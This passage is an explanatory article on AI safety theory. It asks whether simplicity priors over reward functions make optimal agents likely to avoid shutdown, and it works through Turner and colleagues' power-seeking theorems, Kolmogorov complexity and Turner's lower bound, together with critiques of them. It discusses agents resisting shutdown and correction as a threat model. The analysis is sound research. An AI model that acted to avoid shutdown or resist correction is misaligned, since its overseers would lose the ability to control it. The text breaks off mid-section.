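# Simplicity priors over reward functions and the probability of power-seeking goals

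## Reward functions, optimal behaviour and code length

A simplicity prior over reward functions is a probability distribution over the goals an artificial agent might have, in which goals with short descriptions are more likely than goals with long ones. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to choose actions that earn reward, represents a goal as a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number. Algorithmic information theory, which grew out of work by Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s, provides a way to measure the length of the shortest description of such a rule. Researchers in AI safety combine the two to ask how likely it is that an agent would do best by avoiding shutdown, when all they know about its goal is that simple goals are more likely than complicated ones.

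If only contorted goals would make an agent fight for its own survival, then sticking to goals that are simple to write down would produce harmless agents with little extra effort. The idea is plausible, since "fetch the coffee" is short, and a goal that leads a machine to barricade its own power supply sounds like one a person would have to write deliberately. The standard reply, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This reply doesn't establish how often a simple goal makes survival worthwhile.

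Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study goals that score outcomes rather than actions. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with such a goal brings about a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied a prohibitively large amount of information about what the designer wants. A goal described in k bits can carry at most k bits of that information, so a short goal is not enough to prevent catastrophe, although simple behaviour is safe in their model. However, they call an outcome catastrophic when it scores badly by the designer's preferences, and an agent can cause such an outcome without its goal giving it any reason to avoid shutdown. Their result therefore doesn't show how often simple goals favour avoiding shutdown.

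### An agent, an off switch and two rooms

The usual model of an agent's world is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the chance of each next state for each action. The rest of this subject builds on the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The paper keeps both sets finite and at first leaves out reward, so the goal can vary while the world stays fixed.

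A trimmed version of Turner and colleagues' running example has five states. The agent begins at *start*, where it has two actions. One leads to *off*, which it can never leave because every action there leads back to *off*. The other, "carry on", leads to a *hallway*, and from there the agent can go to *room A* or *room B*. It can stay in either room or walk between them, but it can't go back to the hallway. Turner and colleagues call a state like *off* a terminal state and use such states to model shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, the terminal state is the "game over" screen.

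A reward function gives each state a number, so here it is a list of five numbers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives one for the full-size version of this world. For the five states kept here, it assigns 3 to *off*, 1 to each room, and 0 to *start* and the *hallway*. Each number can be read as a rating of the state of the world, which is why the reward of 3 per step continues after the agent is shut down. Under this goal, a world with the agent off rates higher than a world with the agent in a room.

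We compare courses of action by adding up their rewards over time. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.9, shutting down earns 0.9 × 3, then 0.81 × 3, and so on forever, for a total of 27. Carrying on earns nothing in the hallway and then 0.81, 0.729 and so on in a room, for a total of 8.1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest possible total. With this reward function, the optimal policy shuts the agent down.

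For any reward function R on this little world, the comparison boils down to two numbers (after you cancel what the two totals share):

- shutting down scores R(off);
- carrying on scores (1 − γ) × R(hallway) + γ × the larger of R(room A) and R(room B).

The "larger of" appears because an agent that carries on can choose between two rooms, while an agent that shuts down gets the value of *off*.

Whether shutting down is optimal can depend on the discount rate γ, even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose *off* has a reward of 1, room A has a reward of 2, and everything else has a reward of 0. Shutting down is then worth 1, and carrying on is worth 2γ because crossing the hallway delays the reward by one step. The agent should carry on at γ = 0.9 and shut down at γ = 0.4. At γ = 0.5, the two options are equally good.

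Turner and colleagues often remove this complication by letting γ go to 1, which amounts to maximising average reward per step. The hallway then stops mattering, because one step doesn't change an average over an endless future. The optimal choice depends only on whether R(off) is higher than the reward of the better room. Their main results on shutdown use this setting.

An agent with an optimal policy knows its world completely and makes no mistakes. Turner and colleagues concede that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect their conclusions to apply to these policies too, but they haven't proved it.

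### Power-seeking goals, non-power-seeking goals and ties

The following definitions assume a fixed world, current state, discount rate and pair of actions, one of which keeps more options open. A reward function is a *power-seeking goal* (PS) if the best policy that begins with the option-keeping action has a strictly higher return than the best policy that begins with the other action. It is a *non-power-seeking goal* (NPS) if the reverse is true, and a *tie* if the two returns are equal. Every reward function falls into exactly one of these classes, so under any prior the three probabilities add up to 1.

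Ties matter here because the theory makes no prediction about what the agent will do when a goal ties. A reward function that gives every state the same number is always a tie, since no policy can earn more than any other. Many less trivial functions also tie. Suppose the agent maximises average reward and each of *off*, room A and room B is worth either 0 or 1. Of the eight possible goals, three are PS because *off* is worth 0 and at least one room is worth 1. One is NPS because only *off* is worth anything. The other four are ties.

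So PS goals outnumber NPS goals by three to one in this toy count, but they are three times as likely only if the eight goals are equally likely. Tarsney makes an assumption of this kind. To represent complete ignorance about an agent's goal, Tarsney requires a symmetric distribution, under which swapping the values of two outcomes never changes how probable a goal is. Tarsney also gives probability zero to goals that value every outcome equally. If the symmetry rule is applied to the three places where our agent can come to rest, and no two rewards are equal, *off* has the highest reward with probability one third, which leaves two thirds for PS.

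A simplicity prior can violate both assumptions. It may not be symmetric between *off* and room A, because one may be easier to specify in a program. Ties can also have substantial probability, because the function that gives 0 to everything is about as simple as a function can be.

"Power" also means less here than the word usually suggests. Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as relative, so choosing to "live and keep some options open" seeks more power than choosing to die and keep none. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across a range of goals. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a terminal state scores 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has more power only in the sense that it scores 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

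The agent is alone in the two rooms, so its choice harms nobody else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone. Thorstad's objection relies on this gap. The theorems would still hold for an agent that kept its options open so as to be well placed to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. A PS goal is a goal that favours the open option, and showing that such a goal is dangerous takes a further argument.

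### Measuring the length of a goal

To say that one reward function is simpler than another, you need a language to write them in. A universal machine provides one. It is a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. Formally, it is an idealised device with a few tapes and a finite set of rules, but it works much like an interpreter for an ordinary programming language. It reads a string of bits and may eventually stop and print something.

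The theory also requires programs to be self-delimiting. In the version that Gács (2021) describes in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, the machine reads one bit at a time and must determine where the program ends without an end marker, so no program can be the beginning of another. If 10 is a complete program, then 101 and 1001 can't be programs, because the machine would have stopped reading after the second bit.

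The code length of an object x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x. It is better known as Kolmogorov complexity. The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine is also given y as input. The difference matters for reward functions because a program that is given a map of the world can refer to "the terminal state" in a few bits, while a program without one needs more bits to specify that state.

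A program can output any n-bit string x by containing x and copying it out, which puts an upper bound on K(x), the length of the shortest program for x. Gács gives this bound as K(x) ≤ n + 2 log n + c, with logarithms to base 2. The 2 log n term covers the bits that mark where the string ends, and c is a constant that depends on the machine. Most strings have no program much shorter than this bound. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) bit strings shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in 1,024 can have a program that short.

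No algorithm can calculate K(x) for every x. You can keep finding shorter programs that produce x, but there is no general way to know when you have found the shortest one. In practice, people who argue about the code length of goals write an explicit program that produces a goal and count its bits, which gives an upper bound on K. Showing that a particular goal is complicated requires a lower bound, which is far harder to establish.

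Self-delimiting programs are useful for turning lengths into probabilities. If a program of length n gets weight 2^(−n), so that each extra bit halves the weight, the weights of all self-delimiting programs add up to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality. To prove it, match each program with the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with that program. The program 10, for example, gets the interval from 1/2 to 3/4, whose length, 1/4, equals the program's weight. No program is the beginning of another, so the intervals don't overlap, and their total length is at most 1. If every bit string counted as a program, the total weight would be infinite, because the 2^n strings of each length n would together contribute a weight of 1.

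### Two ways to build the prior

The first form of the simplicity prior uses only the shortest program for each computable reward function R, giving R the weight 2^(−K(R)), where K(R) is that program's length. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls this weighting "a rigorous form of Occam's razor". By the Kraft inequality, the weights add up to at most 1. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) points out that the sum is less than 1, so the weights aren't strictly probabilities until each is divided by the total over all reward functions.

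In the second form, a fair coin toss determines each bit the machine reads. The probability that the machine stops and prints R is m(R), which equals the sum of 2^(−length) over every program that prints R, however long. Here too the probabilities of all reward functions sum to less than 1, because some runs never stop and others print something that isn't a reward function. The prior excludes those runs and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

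On the face of it these could be very different priors. A goal might have no short program but a vast crowd of long ones, and then the coin-toss prior would favour it while the shortest-program prior would not. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin published in 1974, rules this out beyond a constant factor. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, states it with the constants showing:

c₁ × 2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ c₂ × 2^(−K(x))

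The constants depend on the machine and not on x. The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program is one of the programs in the sum. The right-hand inequality is more substantive, since it implies that anything with an enormous number of long descriptions must also have a short one.

The two forms of the prior agree up to a constant factor, so switching from one to the other can change the odds between PS and NPS goals by a factor of at most c₂/c₁. Such a factor doesn't affect asymptotic results, but it can matter when estimating the probability of a power-seeking goal. For example, changing the odds by a factor of about 20 can raise that probability from 5% to 50%.

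The choice of universal machine also affects a simplicity prior. By the invariance theorem, switching machines shifts K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, because one machine can run the other's programs using a translator of fixed length. But a translator of only 20 bits can change a prior weight by a factor of about a million, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives examples in which a perverse choice of machine makes a theoretically ideal agent misbehave drastically.

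That ideal agent is AIXI, probably the most familiar example of this kind of prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as starting out ignorant of both its environment and its reward function, considering every computable possibility, and treating simpler ones as exponentially more likely. AIXI's prior represents the agent's own uncertainty about what will earn reward, whereas the prior in the power-seeking question represents an outsider's uncertainty about which goal the agent has.

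### What the weights have to do

In a world with finitely many states, requiring reward functions to be computable hardly restricts anything. A table of finitely many rational numbers is a finite string, and every finite string has a program that prints it, if only by copying it out. In the five-state world with whole-number rewards from 0 to 255, each table fits into 40 bits, so by the copying bound its code length is at most about 51 bits plus the machine's constant.

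Tables with irrational entries can be uncomputable if the digits follow no rule. Excluding those tables makes no practical difference, because whichever of shutdown or carrying on is strictly better under such a table stays strictly better when the entries are rounded finely enough, and the rounded table is computable. In the two-room world, both PS and NPS therefore have probability above zero under any simplicity prior.

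Restricting goals to computable ones doesn't rule out power-seeking ones, so all the safety would have to come from the weights the simplicity prior assigns to goals. Power-seeking goals would have to require longer code than other goals, by enough to make them substantially less probable.

Ten bits is barely more than a single character of ordinary text, but a 10-bit difference in code length changes the odds by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. If the simplest NPS goal takes 30 bits and some PS goal takes 40, the NPS goal is 1,024 times as likely. If those were the only two goals, PS would get about 0.1% of the probability. For a 20-bit difference, the factor is 1,048,576.

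But the prior probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its goals, so many complex goals can together be as probable as one simple goal. For example, 1,024 different PS goals of 40 bits each would together have the same prior probability as the single NPS goal of 30 bits. Comparing only the simplest goal in each class therefore doesn't show which class is more probable.

Ignoring ties, the toy count has three PS goals and one NPS goal. As an invented example, the NPS goal, "1 for *off*, 0 for everything else", might take 20 bits on some machine. Nobody has worked out the real lengths, which would differ from machine to machine. If each PS goal takes 21 bits, the PS goals together are more probable than the NPS goal by three to two. At 22 bits each, the NPS goal is more probable by four to three, and at 30 bits each, by more than 300 to one. The result depends on how many extra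 bits it takes to turn a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on. One obvious way to do this is to add an instruction to the first goal's program that swaps the rewards of *off* and room A.

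## How swapping rewards changes which action is best

In the two-room world, an agent that maximises average reward does best by shutting down only if its goal gives *off* a higher reward than either room. If you swap the rewards of *off* and room A in such a goal, the highest reward moves to room A, and the agent now does best by carrying on. The swap therefore turns every NPS goal into a PS goal. It never turns two different NPS goals into the same PS goal, because repeating the swap recovers the original goal. So any finite collection of goals that includes the swapped version of each member has at least as many PS goals as NPS goals.

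The swap doesn't always turn a goal that favors carrying on into one that favors *off*. Suppose *off* has a reward of 0, room A has 1 and room B has 2. After *off* and room A swap rewards, room B still has the highest reward, so the agent still carries on. Goals like this one can make PS goals outnumber the others.

Turner and colleagues build their theorems on this pairing. Most of the technical work goes into finding out which worlds allow a suitable swap.

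### Candy now or a choice later

Suppose an agent can take a candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. All three outcomes are final, and the agent maximises average reward, so waiting costs it nothing. This is nearly the two-room world again, with candy in the place of *off*. Give the three outcomes the rewards 3, 1 and 0 in every possible order:

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best action |
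|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Take the candy |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Take the candy |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Wait |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Wait |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Wait |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Wait |

Waiting is the best action in four of the six cases. The agent goes wherever the 3 is, and it has to wait to reach two of the three places where the 3 can be.

A single swap would guarantee only that at least as many goals favour waiting as favour candy. Swapping candy with chocolate turns the two candy rows into the third and fourth rows. But you can also swap candy with the hug, which turns the same two rows into the sixth and fifth. Each goal that favours candy therefore has two counterparts that favour waiting, and all of these counterparts are different. If waiting led to a choice of ten treats, there would be ten such swaps, and goals that favour waiting would outnumber those that favour candy by at least ten to one.

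### Counting within an orbit

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions you can make by permuting its rewards among the states. In a world with five states and five different rewards, an orbit has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 members. Repeated rewards make the orbit smaller. A function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the other four has an orbit of five, and a constant function's orbit contains only itself. The candy table covers only the six permutations that keep the rewards of the starting and waiting states fixed. With five different rewards, the full orbit consists of twenty such groups of six, and waiting is best for four of the six functions in each group.

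Turner and colleagues use orbits to give "most" an exact meaning. Action a is optimal over action a′ for most reward functions when, for every reward function R,

|{R′ in the orbit of R : a is strictly better than a′}| ≥ |{R′ in the orbit of R : a′ is strictly better than a}|

where the bars mean "the number of members in". They write this relation as ≥most and compare it to a vote in which each member of the orbit has one ballot. Ties abstain.

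This definition of "most" is weaker than the everyday one in one respect, since it includes even splits and orbits in which no member favours either option. But it is much stronger in another, because the inequality has to hold in every orbit, so a designer can't find an orbit in which goals favouring shutdown are in the majority.

The definition also applies when the reward function is uncertain. A probability distribution over reward functions has an orbit too, which we get by applying each permutation to every reward function in the distribution. We then compare the probability that a is optimal with the probability that a′ is. A known reward function is the special case in which one reward function has probability 1.

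In 2021, Turner and colleagues left open whether the majority of goals favouring power-seeking would be larger in a world with a million suitable permutations than in a world with one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that it can be. Suppose n permutations each turn every goal that favours the smaller set of outcomes into one that favours the larger set, and the resulting goals are all different. Then, in every orbit, goals that favour the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller set by at least n to one. The paper illustrates this with a simplified Pac-Man that has the same structure as the candy example. The player can run into a ghost, or survive and eat either a cherry or an apple. Survival is best in four of the six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

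Turner and Tadepalli also drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. Their proof only needs the agent's decision rule to be retargetable, meaning that permuting the rule's settings moves its choice from the smaller set to the larger one. A rule that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random is trivially retargetable, because Pac-Man survives in two of them. A rule that picks running into the ghost whatever its settings is not retargetable.

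### When one set of options contains a copy of another

In the candy example, it is obvious that waiting offers more. To compare options in larger worlds, Turner and colleagues use state-visit distributions. If an agent starts in state s and follows policy π, its visit distribution is

f(γ) = Σ γ^t E[e(s_t)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where s_t is the state at time t, and e(s_t) is a list with a 1 in that state's entry and 0 everywhere else. The result is a list with one number for each state, which is the discounted number of times the agent expects to be there.

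In the two-room world with γ = 0.9, the policy that shuts down has a visit distribution of 1 for *start* and 9 for *off*. Carrying on and staying in room A gives 1 for *start*, 0.9 for the *hallway* and 8.1 for room A. A policy's total reward is the sum of each entry times that state's reward. The world determines the visit distributions and the goal determines the rewards, so you can study an agent's options without knowing its goal.

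An agent's options in a state are all the visit distributions it can produce from there. Some options are never strictly better than all the others. For example, walking back and forth between rooms A and B forever can't be strictly better than going straight to the better room and staying. Turner and colleagues call an option non-dominated if it is the unique best one for at least one reward function and discount rate.

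One set of options contains a copy of another if some relabelling of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. The relabelling must be an involution, meaning it swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest alone, so doing it twice changes nothing.

Proposition 6.9 in the paper uses this idea to compare two actions, a and a′, in a state s. It has two conditions:

- the options that begin with a contain a copy of the options that begin with a′;
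- the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions (or an equivalent one) in s.

Under these conditions, P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ) for every discount rate γ from 0 to 1, where P(s, a, γ) is the probability that action a is optimal in state s at that discount rate. The reverse relation fails if action a also offers a non-dominated option that isn't part of the copy.

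The first condition is hard to meet, because a relabelling can only rearrange the numbers in a visit distribution, not change them. In the two-room world, no relabelling turns the numbers 1 and 9 into 1, 0.9 and 8.1, so Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply. The hallway causes this mismatch, and it can also reverse the result. With γ = 0.5 and the rewards 0, −1, −10, −100 and −1,000, shutting down is strictly better in 70 of the 120 permutations, and carrying on is strictly better in the other 50. An agent that carries on has to pass through the hallway before it can settle in a room, and with rewards this lopsided, a terrible reward in the hallway is enough to make carrying on worse than shutting down.

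If shutting down also took the agent through a corridor, you could swap the corridor with the hallway and *off* with room A, and Proposition 6.9 would apply at every discount rate.

### Where the agent ends up

Few worlds match up this neatly, so the results on shutdown use average reward, which depends only on the agent's long-run behaviour. Turner and colleagues describe that behaviour with a recurrent state distribution (RSD), which gives the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. It is the limit of (1 − γ) × f(γ) as γ goes to 1. The RSD of the policy that shuts down is 1 for *off* and 0 for every other state, and the RSD of the policy that stays in room A is 1 for room A.

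Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs that the agent can reach from s, D and D′. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and the RSDs in D and D′ share no states with any other RSD that could be strictly best from s. Then P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average), which means that for most reward functions, agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in the larger set.

Corollary 6.14 is the version that covers shutdown. Let x be a state in which the agent can stay forever, and suppose there is at least one other state like that within reach. Then

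P(all RSDs except staying in x, average) ≥most P(staying in x, average).

If there is a third state the agent can stay in, the reverse relation fails. In the two-room world, the agent can stay in *off*, room A or room B, so most ways of swapping the rewards make it best to end up somewhere other than *off*.

The corollary only concerns where an agent ends up. A robot can cross the middle of a room without staying there, so the corollary doesn't imply that it should avoid that spot. But an agent can't leave *off* once it enters, so an agent that does best by ending up elsewhere has to avoid shutdown.

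### The formula for POWER

The theorems about optimal actions don't need a measure of power. Turner and colleagues use theirs, which they write in capitals, to show that the favoured actions also lead to more powerful states. For a distribution D over reward functions,

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R is a random draw from D and V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward available from s under R. They subtract R(s) because the agent can't influence the reward of the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

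When rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the formula gives the scores mentioned earlier, 1/2 for *off* and 2/3 for room A. In *off*, the highest total is R(off) / (1 − γ). Subtracting R(off) and multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ leaves R(off) at any discount rate, and R(off) averages 1/2.

In an intermediate case from the paper's example, the agent can stay in its current state or step to a neighbouring state from which it must come straight back. The POWER of the starting state is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), which approaches 7/12 as γ goes to 1. The neighbouring state adds less POWER than it would if the agent could stay there, because the agent can visit it only every other step.

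These values depend on D. If D always produces the goal that rewards only *off*, then *off* has a POWER of 1 and each room has 0. So Turner and colleagues also compare POWER by counting permuted versions of D. If the options in one state contain a copy of the non-dominated options in another, the first state has more POWER than the second under at least as many versions as it has less.

An action that leads to a state with more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one small world from the paper's appendix, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, but north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3. The northern state gives access to everything the north-eastern one does and more, but it is a detour for most goals.

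### Which worlds have the right symmetry

In 2021 a critic argued at length with Alexander Turner, the paper's first author, about the paper's scope in an online forum. The critic mainly objected that the paper gave no simple description of the worlds its theorems cover, and no reason to think those worlds are the ones that matter. The debate relied mostly on three examples.

An agent is on a one-way street of five places, the last of which is shutdown. At each of the first four, it can stay forever or move one place forward. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, staying in the first place is best with probability 1/5, because that place must have the highest reward of the five. The probability is 1/4 in the second place and 1/3 in the third. So in each of these places most goals favour a step towards shutdown, although staying put would keep more options open.

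Turner replied that the agent still ends up shut down with a probability of only 1/5, as the theorem about destinations predicts. The theorem doesn't determine the individual steps, because an agent that stays for now can still move on later, so the two actions don't lead to separate sets of destinations. Turner agreed that the paper needed to explain this, and Turner and colleagues now call the case their results do settle a "fork in the road", where two actions lead to RSDs that don't overlap. This answers the objection but narrows the claim. For most goals, an agent avoids ending up shut down, but it may still give up options at most steps along the way.

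The paper applies Corollary 6.14 to Pac-Man, treating each possible "game over" screen as a separate terminal state. If a ghost moves at random, a player who survives for now can't guarantee reaching any particular screen in the long run, while immediate death leads to one screen with certainty. Relabelling the screens can't turn probabilities like (0.5, 0.5, 0) into (1, 0, 0), so the corollary doesn't apply in this case.

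The theorems' condition fails in this case, and their conclusion can fail too. Suppose dying now leads to screen X, and surviving leads to screen Y or Z with equal probability. With rewards of 3, 1 and 0, surviving is better in four of the six permutations. With rewards of 3, 2 and 0, dying is better in four of the six. Surviving doesn't give the player two options here, because chance decides between Y and Z. In the real game, the player has many choices left after surviving, which may well make surviving better in most permutations again, but the theorems don't prove this. Turner and colleagues list "irregular stochasticity" among the limits of their results and suggest extending them to sets of RSDs that are almost similar.

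A robot crossing a room could break a vase on the way. Turner and colleagues write that Proposition 6.9 "suggests" that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately. The critic objected that many goals don't involve the vase, and that the rest should split evenly between favouring an intact vase and favouring a broken one. Every state includes a bit that records whether the vase is broken. If you flip that bit throughout a reward function, a goal that favours an intact vase becomes one that favours a broken one, and vice versa.

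Turner answered that the claim concerned only breaking the vase right away, since the robot can break an intact vase later but can't mend a broken one. The critic thought the same flip defeated this narrower claim too, and the two didn't settle the matter.

Both arguments can be correct where the proposition's conditions hold, since "most" requires only that at least as many goals favour leaving the vase alone as favour breaking it. Goals that simply favour an intact vase can be matched one-to-one with goals that simply favour a broken one. The margin then comes from goals under which the robot does best by keeping the vase for a while and breaking it later, because the robot can't restore a broken vase. That margin could be small compared with the weight on goals that ignore the vase, which favour neither action. A simplicity prior may give those goals a great deal of weight, since a program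 that never refers to the vase is likely to be shorter than one that does.

### A vote that fixes no probability

The vote covers every reward function, because each one belongs to an orbit and the inequality holds in every orbit. But the vote doesn't show that an unknown goal is at least as likely to be PS as NPS, because it counts each member of an orbit once, regardless of how probable that member is.

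If you are 99% sure that the agent's goal is the one in the first row of the candy table, the chance that waiting is best is at most 1%, even though waiting is still best for four of the six goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely to be specified than others. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is evidence about the goal. They reply, plausibly but without proof, that it may be hard to specify the members of an orbit that don't reward bad power-seeking.

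Counting the distributions in an orbit does constrain the probabilities when the distribution treats all states alike. If the rewards are independent draws from a single distribution, permuting the states leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so it is the only member of its orbit. At least as many members of an orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, so this joint distribution can't favour the smaller set.

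The symmetric distribution that Tarsney requires has a similar effect. One of Tarsney's definitions of power also compares sets of options after a permutation, and the symmetry then makes an agent at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the less powerful one. But Tarsney gives a case in which one option offers strictly more power in this sense and a random agent is still equally likely to choose either.

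In the abstract of the dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) concludes that, because most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". That conclusion requires a probability distribution over goals that doesn't concentrate on the exceptions, and counting permutations doesn't supply one. Thorstad raises the related objection that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on permuted versions of it.

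A simplicity prior needn't have this symmetry. The theorems apply to its orbit, the set of its permuted versions, so at least as many of those versions favour the open option as favour the closed one. But the prior itself could be one that favours the closed option. To get a probability from the swap, you have to apply it to individual goals and measure how many bits it adds to each goal's program.

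## The lower bound on the probability of power-seeking goals

In 2021 Turner applied the swap to individual goals and counted the extra bits. The result is a lower bound on the probability of power-seeking goals. Take any world that meets the conditions of Proposition 6.9 or Theorem 6.13, and draw the agent's goal from a simplicity prior. Then

P(PS) ≥ 2^(−c) × P(NPS), where c = K(φ) + O(1).

Here φ is the relabelling of states that turns NPS goals into PS goals, and K(φ) is its code length. The O(1) term is a further number of bits that depends on the universal machine but not on the goal or the relabelling. So PS goals can be less probable than NPS goals by a factor of at most 2^c.

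Turner meant the theorem to rule out the hope that only a contorted program could pick out a power-seeking goal, though Turner now considers the theorem correct but irrelevant in practice. Turner's analogy is Minesweeper, where you click tiles on a grid and lose if you hit a mine. Suppose that for every tile, either the tile or its mirror image across the diagonal hides a mine. Adding an instruction to swap the row and column numbers then turns any program that picks a safe tile into one that picks a mined tile, and makes it only a few bits longer. Safe tiles therefore can't be much simpler to pick than mined ones.

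### The proof

The first step is to show that φ turns every NPS goal into a PS goal. Let V_open(R) be the most an agent can earn under the goal R if it begins with the option-keeping action, and let V_close(R) be the most it can earn if it begins with the other action. Let φR be the goal you get by moving R's rewards around according to φ. If R is an NPS goal, then

V_open(φR) ≥ V_close(R) > V_open(R) ≥ V_close(φR).

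The first inequality holds because the option-keeping action offers a relabelled copy of everything the other action offers, and each copy earns under φR what the original earns under R. The strict inequality in the middle is the definition of an NPS goal. The last inequality holds because the same copies earn under R what the originals earn under φR. This requires φ to be its own inverse, which is why the theorems assume an involution. Together, the inequalities give V_open(φR) > V_close(φR), so φR is a PS goal.

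In the two-room world with average reward, if *off* has a reward of 3, each room has a reward of 1, and φ swaps *off* with room A, then the chain is 3 ≥ 3 > 1 ≥ 1. For this step, Turner cites a lemma from Turner and colleagues that has the same structure but uses probabilities of being optimal instead of earnings.

Next comes the code length. Take the shortest program that prints R, and put some code in front of it that runs the program, collects the list of rewards and rearranges the list according to φ. The combined program prints φR, so

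K(φR) ≤ K(R) + K(φ) + O(1) = K(R) + c.

Each extra bit halves a goal's probability under the shortest-program prior, so P(φR) ≥ 2^(−c) × P(R).

All that remains is to add up this inequality over every NPS goal. Different NPS goals have different partners, so the sum doesn't count any PS goal twice:

P(PS) ≥ Σ P(φR) ≥ 2^(−c) × Σ P(R) = 2^(−c) × P(NPS).

The argument for the coin-toss prior is almost the same. Putting the same code in front of any program that prints R, not just the shortest one, gives a longer program that prints φR. So the bound holds for that prior too, without the constants from the coding theorem.

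### From a ratio to a probability

The theorem limits the ratio of two probabilities, and ties take a share of the total. If T is the probability of a tie, then P(NPS) = 1 − T − P(PS). Putting this into the theorem and rearranging gives

P(PS) ≥ (1 − T) / (2^c + 1).

| Extra bits, c | Lowest possible P(PS) if there are no ties |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 |
| 15 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 40 | about 9 × 10^(−13) |
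| 100 | about 8 × 10^(−31) |

If ties have 90% of the probability, every figure in the right-hand column falls to a tenth of its value. A simplicity prior could easily give ties that much, since constant functions have such short descriptions.

Turner describes the result as simplicity priors assigning "non-negligible probability" to power-seeking. That description is defensible if c = 15, at least for someone who thinks the stakes are very high, but not if c = 100.

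### Turner's case that the bound is loose

In a list of questions and answers published with the theorem, Turner responds to the question of whether 2^(−15) is rather weak. Turner says the bound is "very very loose", mainly because the proof counts only the PS goals that you can get by relabelling an NPS goal and leaves out other ways of writing PS goals.

The proof leaves out some of the goals that favor waiting, as the candy example shows. If φ swaps candy with chocolate, it turns the two candy goals into two of the four waiting goals. The other two waiting goals put the highest reward on the hug, and φ only turns them into each other, so they add to P(PS) but not to the bound. If all six goals had the same code length, waiting would be twice as probable as taking the candy, but the bound with c = 15 would guarantee only 1/32,768 of the candy goals' probability, which is too low by a factor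 of 65,536.

Some ties also raise the lower bound, although Turner doesn't mention them. If you replace the strict inequality in the chain with an equality, φR is either a PS goal or another tie, never an NPS goal. For example, R is a tie if *off* and room B are each worth 1 and room A is worth 0. After *off* and room A swap rewards, both rooms are worth 1 and *off* is worth 0, so carrying on is strictly better. You can add the probability of all ties like this one to P(NPS) on the right-hand side of the theorem.

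Turner also expects a large gain from using many permutations at once, which is a separate argument with its own accounting problems.

Turner also writes that most individual NPS goals of interest have a probability below one in a trillion, so it wouldn't be surprising if the bound were loose by several orders of magnitude. This reason is less convincing because the theorem compares the total probabilities of two classes of goals. A class can have a large total even if every goal in it is very improbable, and making every goal less probable by the same factor wouldn't change the ratio of the totals.

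Turner doesn't try to prove that PS goals are at least as probable as NPS goals, on the grounds that some universal machines might make NPS goals particularly short. The proof of the lower bound needs one involution and doesn't depend on how many more options the power-seeking action offers, so it would work equally well with one extra option or a million.

Turner then considers the case where the bound is nearly tight. Almost all of the probability outside ties would then belong to NPS goals, which φ turns into PS goals, so relabelling the whole prior with φ would give almost all of that probability to PS goals. With c = 15 and no ties, the probability of power-seeking under the new prior would be at least 99.997%. Turner finds this troubling if φ is seen as a way that a designer could get a reward function wrong, and considers that view often, but not always, reasonable. But the theorem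 doesn't address which errors designers make, and a designer who tends to forget a term or misplace a decimal point isn't applying φ.

The bound would be trivial if P(NPS) = 0. Turner thinks this is impossible, and adds that it would hardly be reassuring, since power-seeking would then be at least as good as the alternative under every computable goal. Turner is right that it is impossible when the choice is between shutdown and a future that never passes through *off*, because the goal that rewards only *off* is a computable NPS goal.

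### The correction

In the first version of the theorem, Turner wrote that c didn't depend on the environment. The idea was that a short program can find φ, so nobody has to write it down. The program checks the permutations of the states one by one against the theorem's conditions and stops at the first that passes.

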